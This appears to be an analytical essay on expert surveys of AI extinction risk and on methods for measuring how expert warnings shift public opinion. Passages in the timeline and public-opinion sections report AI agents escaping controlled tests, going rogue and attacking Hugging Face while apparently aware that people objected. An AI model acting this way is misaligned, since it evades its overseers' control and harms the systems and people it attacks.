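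In the 2023 round, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform humans at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation by 2116. In the 2024 round, the two dates were 2042 and 2098. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every job. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet it was 69 years later in the 2023 round and 56 years later in the 2024 round.

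Different people answered the two questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers. The lead-up to each question also differed. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just been thinking about a job that is hard to automate will probably choose a later date. Respondents who got the question about tasks had no such preliminary questions, and Grace told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

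Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models, explains it by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But both questions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". RAND's reviewers missed that instruction, so researchers hurrying through the survey could have missed it too.

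A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Grace asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. She gave the other half a set of future years and asked how likely the milestone was by each. For machines that outperform humans at every task, the forecasts reached a 50% chance in 17 years among people asked for years, and in 34 years among people asked for probabilities. The 2047 date combines both groups' answers, so it also depends on how the analyst combines them. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement.

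These gaps suggest that most respondents put a forecast together on the spot, using whatever the question brings to mind, rather than reporting one they already held. About 200 of the 2,752 people who answered questions about dates gave at least one impossible set of answers, in which the chance that something had already happened went down as time passed. Grace and colleagues excluded these answers. Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American that he doubted most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and these results support his doubt.

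Grace and colleagues reply that the average of many noisy guesses can still be accurate. This is true when people err in different directions and their mistakes cancel out. But if a question's wording pushes everyone the same way, the error stays in the average however many people answer. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that large framing effects are evidence against the accuracy of even the combined answers.

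Answers to the extinction questions were more consistent than answers to the questions about dates. In 2023, 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, and 41% did so when the question limited this to the next hundred years. When the question specified that humans had failed to control AI, the figure was 51%. As in 2022, respondents rated this narrower event as more likely than the broader one that includes it, which is an error, but a gap of four percentage points is much less serious than the 69-year gap in the answers about dates.

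Dietterich also objected that some questions told respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything. Not all researchers accept this; in the UCL survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence was inevitable and 24% disagreed. Dietterich's objection applies to the "extremely bad" question, which includes the assumption, but not to the questions about extinction or disempowerment, whose medians were just as high. Tim van Erven's complaint that ESPAI names no mechanism is also only partly right, because the version about losing control gives one, though without specifying how control would be lost.

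A more serious problem is that respondents have to answer every version with a percentage. In an experiment that Grace and colleagues cite as a limitation of their own work, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about the risk of extinction from AI in two ways. One group simply gave a probability. The other first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered as "one in" some number. The second group's estimates were nearly a million times lower.

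Grace doubts that AI researchers would do the same. She argues that a researcher whose real estimate was one in a million would naturally write 0% or 1%, and would be unlikely to write 5%. She also points out that respondents who have thought a lot about the subject, and have presumably come across other small risks, give slightly higher answers than the rest. These arguments are sensible, but an experiment would be a better test. Grace could give the lightning example to a random half of the next round's respondents and compare their answers with those of the other half.

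### Why 3% and 5% can both be right

The UCL survey's 3% and ESPAI's 5% measure different things. The first is the share of people who named existential risk as their greatest worry, and the second is a median probability.

The share of researchers who mention extinction in the UCL survey can't be worked out from the ESPAI's median estimate of how likely extinction is, or vice versa. If every AI researcher thought extinction was 5% likely but worried most about misinformation, the UCL figure would be zero and the ESPAI median would be 5%. If 3% of researchers were certain of extinction and the rest thought it impossible, the UCL figure would be 3% and the ESPAI median would be zero.

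The questions also measure different things. The UCL question was open, so respondents answered in their own words without being prompted to consider extinction. That makes it a good measure of salience, meaning how prominent a danger is in people's minds. ESPAI's extinction questions are closed, so everyone who receives one has to consider the same outcome, including people who would never have raised it. Some of them may give a number only because there is a box to fill in, although they can enter zero and many do.

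The 3% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. They used 51 categories and could put an answer in as many as three. Existential risk accounted for 3.4% of answers, but there were separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). If no answer fell into two of these, they would add up to 12%, more than the 10.6% for malicious use, the largest single category. But the categories for malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use also have a lot in common, and nearly a quarter of answers mentioned at least one of them.

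Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories. She also says that the 3% figure is incomplete, because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI, and that the value of the answers is not in predicting what will happen. Her headline continues "Our survey suggests not", which is a stronger claim than she makes in the article.

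Grace regards ESPAI as the stronger survey, partly because 15% of invitees responded to it in 2023, compared with 4% for the UCL survey. This comparison is a little unfair because the 15% includes everyone who answered at least one question, while the 4% includes only the responses that the UCL team analysed after dropping about a fifth of the completed questionnaires. About 14% of invitees finished ESPAI and 5% finished the UCL survey, so ESPAI's response rate is still much higher. The UCL team also offered no payment and report no comparison with people who did not reply. They acknowledge that people who chose to answer are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

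A survey with a higher response rate has less room for bias, but it isn't necessarily less biased. ESPAI's response rate fell to 10% in the 2024 round, about what one analysis of online surveys would predict for such a long mailing list.

### Who paid for ESPAI

Open Philanthropy, a large funder with ties to effective altruism, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2023 research. Some researchers suspect that such backers influenced the survey. Grace replies that money for this work is easy to find, and that much of the survey's funding went to respondents to reduce bias. She writes that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on making the sample more representative and then distort the results to thank the funders.

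The survey's design is more reassuring than anyone's motives. Grace and colleagues preregistered their 2023 analysis, published the questions and anonymised answers, and kept most of the wording from 2016, when AI Impacts was almost unknown. They also published results that someone trying to raise alarm would not have wanted. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%.

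None of this answers Nirit Weiss-Blatt's complaint about who sets the agenda. Grace told Scientific American that at least one survey should ask about extinction, though not only about extinction. That seems reasonable, especially since ESPAI also asks about misinformation, inequality and bias. The UCL team chose an open question because they believe a few powerful voices dominate the debate. In both cases, readers have to take the choice of question into account, and they can do so without suspecting anyone of dishonesty.

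### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think better surveys would not help. In a 2024 essay, they considered three ways to estimate the probability of extinction from AI and argued that no method can produce an estimate reliable enough for policy. They restated this argument in September 2026.

The most familiar way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash because there have been millions of crashes, but AI has never wiped out a species, and no other event is similar enough to use in its place. Another way is to calculate the probability from a well-tested theory, as astronomers can for an asteroid impact when they know the asteroid's orbit. Nobody has such a theory of how advanced AI would behave or how societies would respond to it.

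Surveys collect personal judgements, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not think that a forecaster's good record on other questions makes their judgement about AI risk trustworthy. People can show skill at predicting elections because elections happen often. Checking whether someone is right to call an event 1% likely rather than 0.1% would take hundreds or thousands of comparable forecasts with known outcomes. They conclude that governments should not justify costly restrictions with numbers that reasonable people can reject, and should prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

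Disagreement between surveys is a reason to doubt their figures. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by another team, which asked authors at two of the same conferences the "extremely bad" question and got a median answer of 2%. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. These estimates differ by a factor of about eight, and no past event can settle whether to believe the experts, who know more about AI, or the superforecasters, who have better forecasting records.

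Grace replies that governments have to guess anyway, but that doesn't settle how accurate the guess needs to be. Suppose a law would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, and count only the eight billion or so people alive today. If the risk is 5%, the law saves 40 million lives on average. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, it saves about 3 million. If the true figure is a million times smaller than 5%, roughly the gap in Karger's experiment, it saves 40. An expensive law might be worth passing to save 3 million or 40 million lives, but not to save 40. So a guess that is wrong by a factor of ten can still be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor's main challenge is that nobody can show the error is that small.

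Grace uses the figures as a reason for further analysis, which requires less certainty than this calculation. Sarma and colleagues also advise against building plans around a single estimate. They compare AI to a war over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is. A scenario justifies this kind of preparation if it is plausible and would be very damaging if nobody had prepared. Evidence that many researchers take a catastrophe seriously can help show that it is plausible, even if their probability estimates are unreliable.

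Sarma and colleagues also point out that even an accurate forecast that something has a 20% chance of happening gives an official little information about whether a given policy would change that chance. None of ESPAI's extinction questions covers how the risk would differ if governments, for example, licensed large AI systems or paid for more safety research. The Delphi panel of late 2025 came closer, because its members estimated each risk both with and without precautions.

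## How an effect of expert opinion can be measured

The effect of a survey or statement is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if nobody had published it. Researchers call the imagined alternative the counterfactual. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, write the effect of an event on one person's attitude as

effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

where Y(1) is the person's attitude if they know about the event and Y(0) is the attitude the same person would have if they didn't. Someone who has read the 2023 extinction statement can report Y(1), but Y(0) is gone for good.

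Sometimes it is easy to guess what would have happened otherwise. Graham and Coppock give the example of a skydiver who lands safely with a parachute, since everyone knows roughly how the jump would have ended without one. Nobody knows nearly as much about how Congress would have treated AI in 2023 without the open letters, so a researcher has to find a substitute for that unobserved outcome.

### Randomised experiments

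The best comparison group is one chosen at random. A researcher can show the extinction statement to a random half of a sample, show the other half an unrelated text, and ask everyone how worried they are about AI. The two halves should be alike in age, politics and everything else, apart from chance differences that shrink as the sample grows. If the people who read the statement are more worried than the others, and the gap is larger than chance would explain, the statement caused the extra worry.

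Showing expert statements to a random half of participants is a good way to measure effects on anything people can report within minutes, such as how likely they think a catastrophe is or whether they support a law. The method works badly for grants and legislation, because a researcher cannot randomly choose which governments see a statement.

The most common mistake is to assume that an experiment's result holds outside the questionnaire. Participants read the text because they are asked to, but most of the public never sees it, and those who do may read a rebuttal the same day or forget it within a week. An experiment can also understate a publication's effect if the comparison group already knows about it. Jacob Coxon's resignation post had more than 170 million views about a week after he wrote it, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*.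 A researcher testing the post on Americans in October 2026 would struggle to find many who had heard nothing about it.

Experiments on people reading alone also leave out common knowledge, which the Center for AI Safety hoped to create with its statement. If the statement works mainly by making colleagues willing to speak in front of one another, these experiments will miss most of its effect.

### Surveys before and after an event

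Unexpected events sometimes happen while a survey is under way. In *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández explain how to compare people interviewed before such an event with those interviewed after it. They apply the method to the terrorist attack on Charlie Hebdo in January 2015, which happened while the European Social Survey was interviewing people in France. The method suits measuring public opinion in the days around a sudden event, and one advantage is that people learn of the event as they normally would.

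The comparison is valid only if nothing else relevant changed at the time of the event, and if the date of a person's interview is unrelated to their opinions. The second condition fails if, for example, interviewers finish one region before they start on the next. A warning about AI might also make worried people more willing to answer a questionnaire about AI, so that concern appears to rise even though nobody has changed their mind.

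These problems are common. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* reports more than 45 million placebo tests on surveys from 40 countries. Placebo tests look for an effect where there should be none. Standard methods should find a false effect in 5% of them, but they found one in more than 10%. The main causes were changes in who answered the surveys and trends unrelated to the event.

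Asking the same people twice solves the problem of a changing sample. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a Harvard talk that Soares gave about his own book on the dangers of AI. Their average risk estimate rose by six percentage points. But there was no comparison group, the audience had chosen to come, and people who have just heard an author make his case may feel some pressure to agree, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. The rise also came after an hour of talk and discussion, which is much more than most people get from a headline about a joint statement.

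### What else happened at the time

The longer the gap between two surveys, the more events could explain a change in the results. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that support for regulating AI among local elected officials rose from 56% in a survey in spring 2022 to 74% in a second survey in May and June 2023. Between the surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter. The extinction statement came out at about the time of the second survey. The two surveys alone cannot show how much of the 18-point rise was due to the letters and how much to ChatGPT. Hatz and her colleagues discuss the change mainly as a response to ChatGPT but say they cannot rule out other influences.

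| Date | Expert surveys and warnings | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | Pause letter | OpenAI releases GPT-4 about a week before the letter |
| May 2023 | Hinton leaves Google to speak freely about risk; extinction statement | Public attention to ChatGPT and its rivals continues to grow |
| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" letter | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face; Anthropic and OpenAI disclose escapes from tests; protests against data centres |
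| September 2026 | Coxon resigns and colleagues support him; AI Impacts publishes its 2024 survey | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra; heads of AI companies call for a slowdown; midterm campaign |

The most important event to coincide with expert warnings in 2026 was the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and tools. The attackers were OpenAI's own agents, AI systems that work on long tasks without supervision, which had escaped from a controlled test. At first, neither company knew what the agents had done. Pfeiffer and Huo (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns*, reported on NPR that more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents had gone rogue over several months and that another group had compromised part of OpenAI's infrastructure. Transcripts of the Hugging Face attack suggest that the agents recognised that people would not want them to do this and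 carried on. According to PBS, Anthropic and OpenAI announced about a week apart that models had broken out of tests.

When Coxon resigned on 8 September, Americans had already been hearing news all summer about AI systems escaping human control. When asked what made the latest warnings different from earlier ones, Huo first mentioned the rogue agents. A software executive quoted in Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* said that the Anthropic posts and the hack had together changed how his customers talked about security. He may well be right, but his account doesn't show how much each contributed.

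Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, write that calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies after the resignation "further fueled" the surge in attention. Muñoz and colleagues call the reactions that an event provokes "collateral events". The executives' influence is arguably part of Coxon's if his post prompted them to speak, but it isn't if they would have spoken anyway.

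Frequent polls can separate the effects of some of these events, but no monthly poll could separate the effect of the pause letter from that of GPT-4. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, reports that the share of Americans who called AI's impact on society negative rose from 36% in an August Reuters/Ipsos poll, taken after the Hugging Face attack, to 39% in one that ended on 20 September. The first news of the attack cannot explain a rise after August, though its delayed effects might. But the September poll had only 1,277 respondents, and if the August poll was about as large, sampling error could produce a three-point gap.

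Organisers also choose when to release a statement. Muñoz and colleagues warn that a before-and-after comparison can mislead if someone timed the event for reasons related to the outcome. Organisers of an open letter have good reason to publish when people are already paying attention, and Max Tegmark explained the pause letter by pointing to GPT-4.

A warning may have a large effect only after a frightening incident. Fortune (2026) compares Coxon's post, which passed 100 million views within days, with two earlier resignation posts. Jan Leike's, on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, drew about a million in 48 hours. Fortune overstates the similarity when it calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, since Leike complained about his employer's safety culture and Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone within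 years. Still, the difference in attention is so large that the timing probably mattered. If the effect required both the hack and Coxon's resignation, there is no correct way to divide the credit between them.

### Time series and comparison issues

Some outcomes are counted regularly, such as monthly grants to safety research, applications to a training programme or bills that mention AI. For these, a researcher can use an interrupted time series, projecting the trend from before a publication and checking whether later figures depart from it. The method needs many observations from before the publication. Hatz and colleagues note that the number of AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, but two annual totals are too few to tell whether the increase departed from the earlier trend.

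Seasonal patterns are a common source of error. The House of Representatives began a seven-week recess in September 2026, so a count of new bills could fall after Coxon's warning even if the warning had persuaded every member. Delays also cause errors, because a foundation may announce a grant months after deciding to make it.

A comparison issue can remove some of the changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose a pollster asks about AI and climate change shortly before and shortly after an expert warning about AI. These numbers are invented:

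| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about AI | 40% | 52% | +12 points |
| Worried about climate change | 50% | 54% | +4 points |

The difference between the changes is

12 − 4 = 8 points

Concern about AI rose by 8 points more than concern about climate change. This difference is the effect of the warning only if concern about AI would also have risen by 4 points, to 44%, without the warning. This is the parallel trends assumption, and the table does not show whether it holds. It would be more believable if the two figures had risen and fallen together in earlier polls.

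Subtracting the 4 points removes the effect of anything that makes people more anxious in general, such as a recession, but not the effect of events that concern only AI. For example, if the release of a new AI model in the same week accounted for 5 of the 8 points, the warning added only 3, but the table would look the same. The 8 points are also subject to sampling error. If each of the four percentages came from a separate sample of 1,000 people, the margin of error would be about 6 points either way.

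The choice of comparison issue can also bias the estimate. A Chapman University survey, described in Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), found that Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of cyberterrorism or climate change. Cyberterrorism would be a poor comparison issue for measuring the effect of the September 2026 warnings. Coxon wrote that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything", so his posts could have made people more afraid of cyberattacks too. Subtracting that increase from the rise in fear of AI would make the effect of his posts look too small.

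### Asking people what influenced them

Researchers who study careers often have no earlier measurements, so they ask people why they chose their career. In another invented example, 100 people who recently joined safety research fill in a questionnaire. Thirty name an expert statement as an influence, and eight of those call it decisive. Neither 30 nor 8 measures the counterfactual effect on recruitment, which is the number of people in the field minus the number who would be there if the statement had never been made.

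The 30 will include people who were already applying for jobs when they read the statement and found it encouraging. Even some of the eight might have read the same argument in a book a few months later and made the same decision. But some of the 70 who did not mention the statement may have joined because of a university course that a professor started after reading it.

If three of the eight would have stayed out of the field without the statement, along with one of the other 22 who named it and six of the 70 who did not, then the statement brought in ten of the 100. That number does not appear in the answers. Even ten could be too high, because the sample leaves out people whom the statement put off, and if jobs were limited, other applicants would have filled the ten places.

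People also can't reliably report their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements, and sometimes don't notice that something has influenced them. Graham and Coppock describe a different problem, which is that people may answer a question about influence by expressing a view they already held. In a 2017 poll, 29% of Alabama voters said that allegations of sexual misconduct made them more likely to support the Senate candidate Roy Moore. Most of them probably meant that they supported him anyway. Similarly, a recruit might name Hinton's signature as an influence only because she agrees with him.

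Graham and Coppock recommend asking people what their attitude is now, and then what it would have been if they had not known about the event. Using randomised experiments as the standard, they found that this format was much less biased than the usual "more or less likely" question. A later note of corrections, *Errata*, leaves that conclusion unchanged. A survey of recruits could ask, "How likely is it that you would be doing this work if you had never heard of the statement?" The answers would still be guesses, but they would bear directly on the statement's effect.

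### Tracing citations

Grant pages, laws and transcripts of hearings sometimes cite an expert survey or statement by name. A citation is good evidence that whoever made it knew of the source and thought it would help their case, and earlier drafts can show when it was added. This makes citations useful for studying policy and funding, where experiments are rarely possible.

When a policymaker cites a survey or warning, the citation is better evidence that they knew of it than that it changed their decision. A senator who has wanted to regulate AI for years may quote a recent warning to support that position. If a bill's main provisions were drafted before the warning was published, the warning cannot have caused them, though it might have won the bill more votes.

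Counting citations can also miss real influence, because conversations that are never cited may change how a politician votes. Hindustan Times reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the House, heard many questions about AI in the week of Coxon's resignation, including from two parents who approached him at his daughter's field hockey game to ask what was going on.

### When the outcome comes first

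Safety research may produce expert surveys and statements as well as benefit from them. When a supposed effect is really the cause, this is called reverse causation. Open Philanthropy has funded both safety research and ESPAI. If grants to safety research rose after an ESPAI round, the survey might have persuaded donors. But a donor who already believed in the danger could have funded both, and whichever came first would look like the cause of the other.

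Growth in the field has a similar effect on signatures. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fifth of a field's 500 researchers sign a statement, giving it 100 signatures. Grants then help the field grow to 2,000 researchers. If a fifth of them sign the next statement, it gets 400 signatures, although researchers are no more worried than before. Similarly, ESPAI received nearly six times as many replies in its 2024 round as in 2016 because AI Impacts had invited twelve times as many people, even though a smaller share of them replied.

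If the size of a field can be counted, measuring the share of its members who sign a statement avoids mistaking growth in the field for a change of opinion. For funding, the most useful check is whether grants were already increasing before publication, since a survey cannot have caused an increase that began before anyone had seen its results. The relevant dates are those on which funders made their decisions.

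## Effects on public opinion

A warning about AI can convince people that a danger is real without changing how much they care about it, so they may still rank it far below food prices. A warning can also make AI more salient, meaning more prominent compared with other issues, without leading anyone to sign a petition or change their vote. Claims about belief, salience and willingness to act therefore each need their own evidence, and most studies measure only one or two of the three.

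### The gateway belief model

The best-tested theory of how expert opinion affects the public comes from research on climate change. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) describe a chain of effects that they call the gateway belief model:

1. A person learns that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate, and raises her estimate of how many agree.
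2. She becomes more confident that climate change is happening and that humans cause it, and she worries about it more.
3. Her new beliefs and worry make her more supportive of public action.

Researchers tested the model on 1,104 Americans. Ten groups saw a version of the message that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. An eleventh group read unrelated news. Everyone answered the same questions before and after, on scales from 0 to 100.

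The message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 points compared with the unrelated news. For the later steps, van der Linden and colleagues estimated how far a one-point change in one answer went with a change in the next. Multiplying their figures along the chain gives the effect that the model predicts for each outcome:

belief that climate change is happening = 12.8 × 0.12 = 1.54

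belief that humans cause it = 12.8 × 0.15 = 1.92

worry = (12.8 × 0.07) + (1.54 × 0.07) + (1.92 × 0.13) = 1.25

support for action = (1.54 × 0.08) + (1.92 × 0.08) + (1.25 × 0.19) = 0.51

So even if every step works as described, the message raises support for action by about half a point out of 100.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argued in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017) that the experiment had not shown even that. Only the first step compares people who saw the message with people who didn't. The later steps pool the two groups, so they show that people whose estimates rose more also tended to become more worried, which could happen for other reasons. When Kahan compared the groups directly, he found no statistically significant difference in belief, worry or support. Belief in climate change rose to the same median among people who saw the scientists' message and people who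 got the Star Wars story instead.

Kahan is right about the design, but his comparison is too imprecise to rule out an effect as small as the one the model predicts. The group that read unrelated news was one of eleven, so it had only about 100 members. People who saw the message were 2.5 points more supportive of action, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the true effect could be zero, half a point or several points.

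Later studies were much larger. *The Gateway Belief Model*, a replication with 6,301 Americans, again supports the proposed chain. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* pools 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. In these experiments, reading about scientific agreement a single time had a fairly large average effect on how much agreement people perceived (0.55 standard deviations) and a small one on their own beliefs (0.12).

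*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with 10,527 people. The table shows its results, in standard deviations (d), next to Kahan's comparison of the two groups in the 2015 experiment.

| Outcome | 2015 experiment: gap between groups, in points out of 100 | 27 countries: effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
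| Estimate of scientific agreement | 12.8 | 0.47 |
| Beliefs about climate change | 1.3 to 2.6, not significant | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Worry | 2.5, not significant | 0.05, possibly zero |
| Support for public action | 2.5, not significant | no direct effect |

If one person who saw the message and one who didn't are picked at random, an effect of 0.47 means that the first has about a 63% chance of giving the higher answer. At 0.10 the chance is 53%, where 50% would mean no effect. People readily accept that scientists agree, but the message has much less effect on what they themselves think or want.

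Većkalov and colleagues also tested a stronger message, which added that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis. It worked no better than the plain message, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to move the public by conveying how alarmed experts are.

Critics have worried that such messages polarise people. *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* cites studies in which the messages backfired among Americans with strong free-market views or among politically sophisticated Republicans. In the international results, however, the message had larger effects on people who leaned right or distrusted climate scientists, probably because they had underestimated the agreement by more. The effects may also wear off. In an experiment by Deryugina and Shurchkov, which Kahan also cites, American participants became more convinced of human-caused climate change immediately after the message,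 but six months later the difference was no longer significant.

### Why AI is a harder case

Climate campaigners can cite a level of scientific agreement that is much higher than people expect. Van der Linden's participants initially guessed that 67% of climate scientists agreed that humans are causing climate change, while the actual figure was 97%. The closest equivalent for AI is the latest ESPAI result, that 51% of researchers put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. This is not a consensus, and it might reassure someone who had expected a large majority of researchers to be that worried.

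Telling people the experts' median estimate of AI risk could also lower their own estimates. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was around 1%, but the median was 15% and the mean 26%. ESPAI's median was then 5%, for an outcome that included disempowerment and had no deadline. Americans who adopted the researchers' figure would become more worried if they had started at 1% and less worried if they had started at 15%. Rethink Priorities warns that people may not fully grasp what their percentages imply, so this comparison is tentative. Still, publishing the experts' median could bring opinions closer together without making the average person more afraid.

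A joint statement avoids this problem by giving no number. Researchers could test how much the signatories' names matter by giving everyone in a sample the same arguments and showing the names to a random half. The closest studies on AI test either the arguments alone or the arguments combined with the authority of the people making them.

### Experiments with messages about AI

A master's student at Oxford randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles on how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. One article was frightening, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article changed beliefs the most. Among its readers, 9% called the existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. The share who called it "extremely low" was a third of the share in the control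 group.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the differences between their effects were not significant. The frightening article increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. The effects on willingness to act were smaller. Readers of the frightening and hopeful articles were somewhat more likely to say they would look for more information or talk to someone about the risk.

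Random assignment makes this good evidence that reading about AI risk can change people's answers. It is weaker evidence that fear caused the change, because the study used only one article of each kind, and the articles differed in more than tone. For instance, readers found the frightening one less credible. The student also tested many outcomes, which makes chance findings more likely, and asked about them right after people finished reading.

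*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared messages on six themes and found that existential risk did badly. The researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 about 18 short messages on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. This method makes people choose between messages, whereas a rating scale would let them call everything important.

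Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk scored lowest overall, and lowest or second lowest in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six themes. For both jobs and children, a plain description of the risk scored higher than an appeal to consensus. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public.

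The results support a narrower conclusion, because a message can come last in a ranking and still persuade people. Respondents judged for themselves what would move them to act, and nobody measured their views before and after they saw the messages. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also did moderately well, so Americans do care about some kinds of catastrophe. They may want to be able to picture how a catastrophe would happen.

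Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, held in the summer of 2026, in which conservative and liberal Americans reacted moment by moment to a script on AI risk. In July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

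For the August sessions, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of OpenAI's agents escaping from a test and attacking Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. The company reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect", and that people no longer dismissed catastrophic risks as scaremongering.

Of these studies, the dial tests come closest to comparing an expert warning with a real event, and the event was more effective. This favours the by-product view that new systems and incidents change minds directly. But Engagious gives no sample size, and it also changed other parts of the script between rounds, such as adding an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. The warnings also came from executives with products to sell, and conservatives might trust an academic more or less than an executive.

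Engagious reports that people in the July sessions supported six proposed rules for AI, such as mandatory reporting of incidents and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This result also fits poorly with the gateway belief model. If people will support regulation because of concerns about jobs or their children, they don't have to be persuaded about extinction first.

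### What a book talk changed

The Harvard event in March 2026 allowed more time for persuasion than any of these messages. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered objections and questions for most of an hour. Kestin and Soares report that the median estimate of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%, on a question that told people to assume AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Most of the 89 people who answered both surveys did not change their estimate at all. The less people had heard about the subject before, the more likely they were to raise their estimate:

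| How much people had heard about the risk before | Respondents | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The last row represents ten people, two of whom changed their minds, so it provides almost no evidence about experts. The other rows match what Većkalov and colleagues found for climate change, where the message had the largest effect on people who had not heard it before. If the same is true of AI, each new warning should persuade fewer people as the audience becomes more familiar with the subject.

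This self-selected audience was already ten times as pessimistic as ESPAI's respondents before the talk, so its reaction is a poor guide to how the wider public would respond.

### How Americans received the extinction statement

On 2 and 3 June 2023, days after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk from AI, Rethink Priorities showed the text to 2,407 American adults. It estimated that 59% of American adults agreed that reducing this risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and that 26% disagreed.

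Agreement with the same sentence varied considerably in other samples. Kestin and Soares cite a YouGov poll from July 2023 in which 70% of 1,001 voters agreed, and a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates in which about 40% did. At Soares's talk, 93% agreed before he spoke. The low figure for students fits Rethink Priorities' finding that Americans aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree.

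None of these surveys shows that the statement changed anyone's mind, because everyone in them read it. A better clue comes from Rethink Priorities, which asked Americans in April, before the statement, and again in June how much they worried about the negative effects of AI in their daily lives. The share who worried only a little or not at all was 71% in April and 68% in June. A randomly chosen person in June had about a 52% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen person in April, and the difference could have been due to chance.

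Between the two polls, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the dangers of AI and hundreds of experts signed the statement. If these events had a large immediate effect on everyday worry, the June poll should have shown it. The poll could have missed a slower effect, and people might have come to see AI as more dangerous without worrying about it day to day. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, found that public awareness of existential risk from AI rose from 7% in early 2023 to 12% by mid-year. ChatGPT's growing fame could explain that rise just as easily as the warnings could.

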